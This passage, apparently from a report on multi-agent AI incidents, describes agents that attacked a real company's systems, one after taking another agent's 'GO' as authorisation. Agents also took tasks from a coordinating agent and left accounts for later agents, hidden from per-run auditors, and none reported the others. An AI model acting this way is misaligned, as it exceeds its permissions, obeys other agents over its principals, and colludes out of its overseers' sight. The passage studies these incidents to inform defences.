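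The messages also changed what agents did. One OpenAI agent recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A negotiating agent could make the same mistake if a counterparty said the deal was already approved. Permission should come through a channel that only the principal can use.

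One agent's log may not show where its instructions came from. METR sampled 30 agents from the OpenAI incident and found that nine had received tasks from a single coordinating agent, sometimes through other agents. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. An auditor who examined each run separately could easily have missed the connection.

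Anderson found no evidence that any OpenAI agent tried to report the others. Some refused to take part, and at least one posted its refusal on the board, where only other agents would see it. A firm could give its agents a direct way to alert a person, and test whether they use it.
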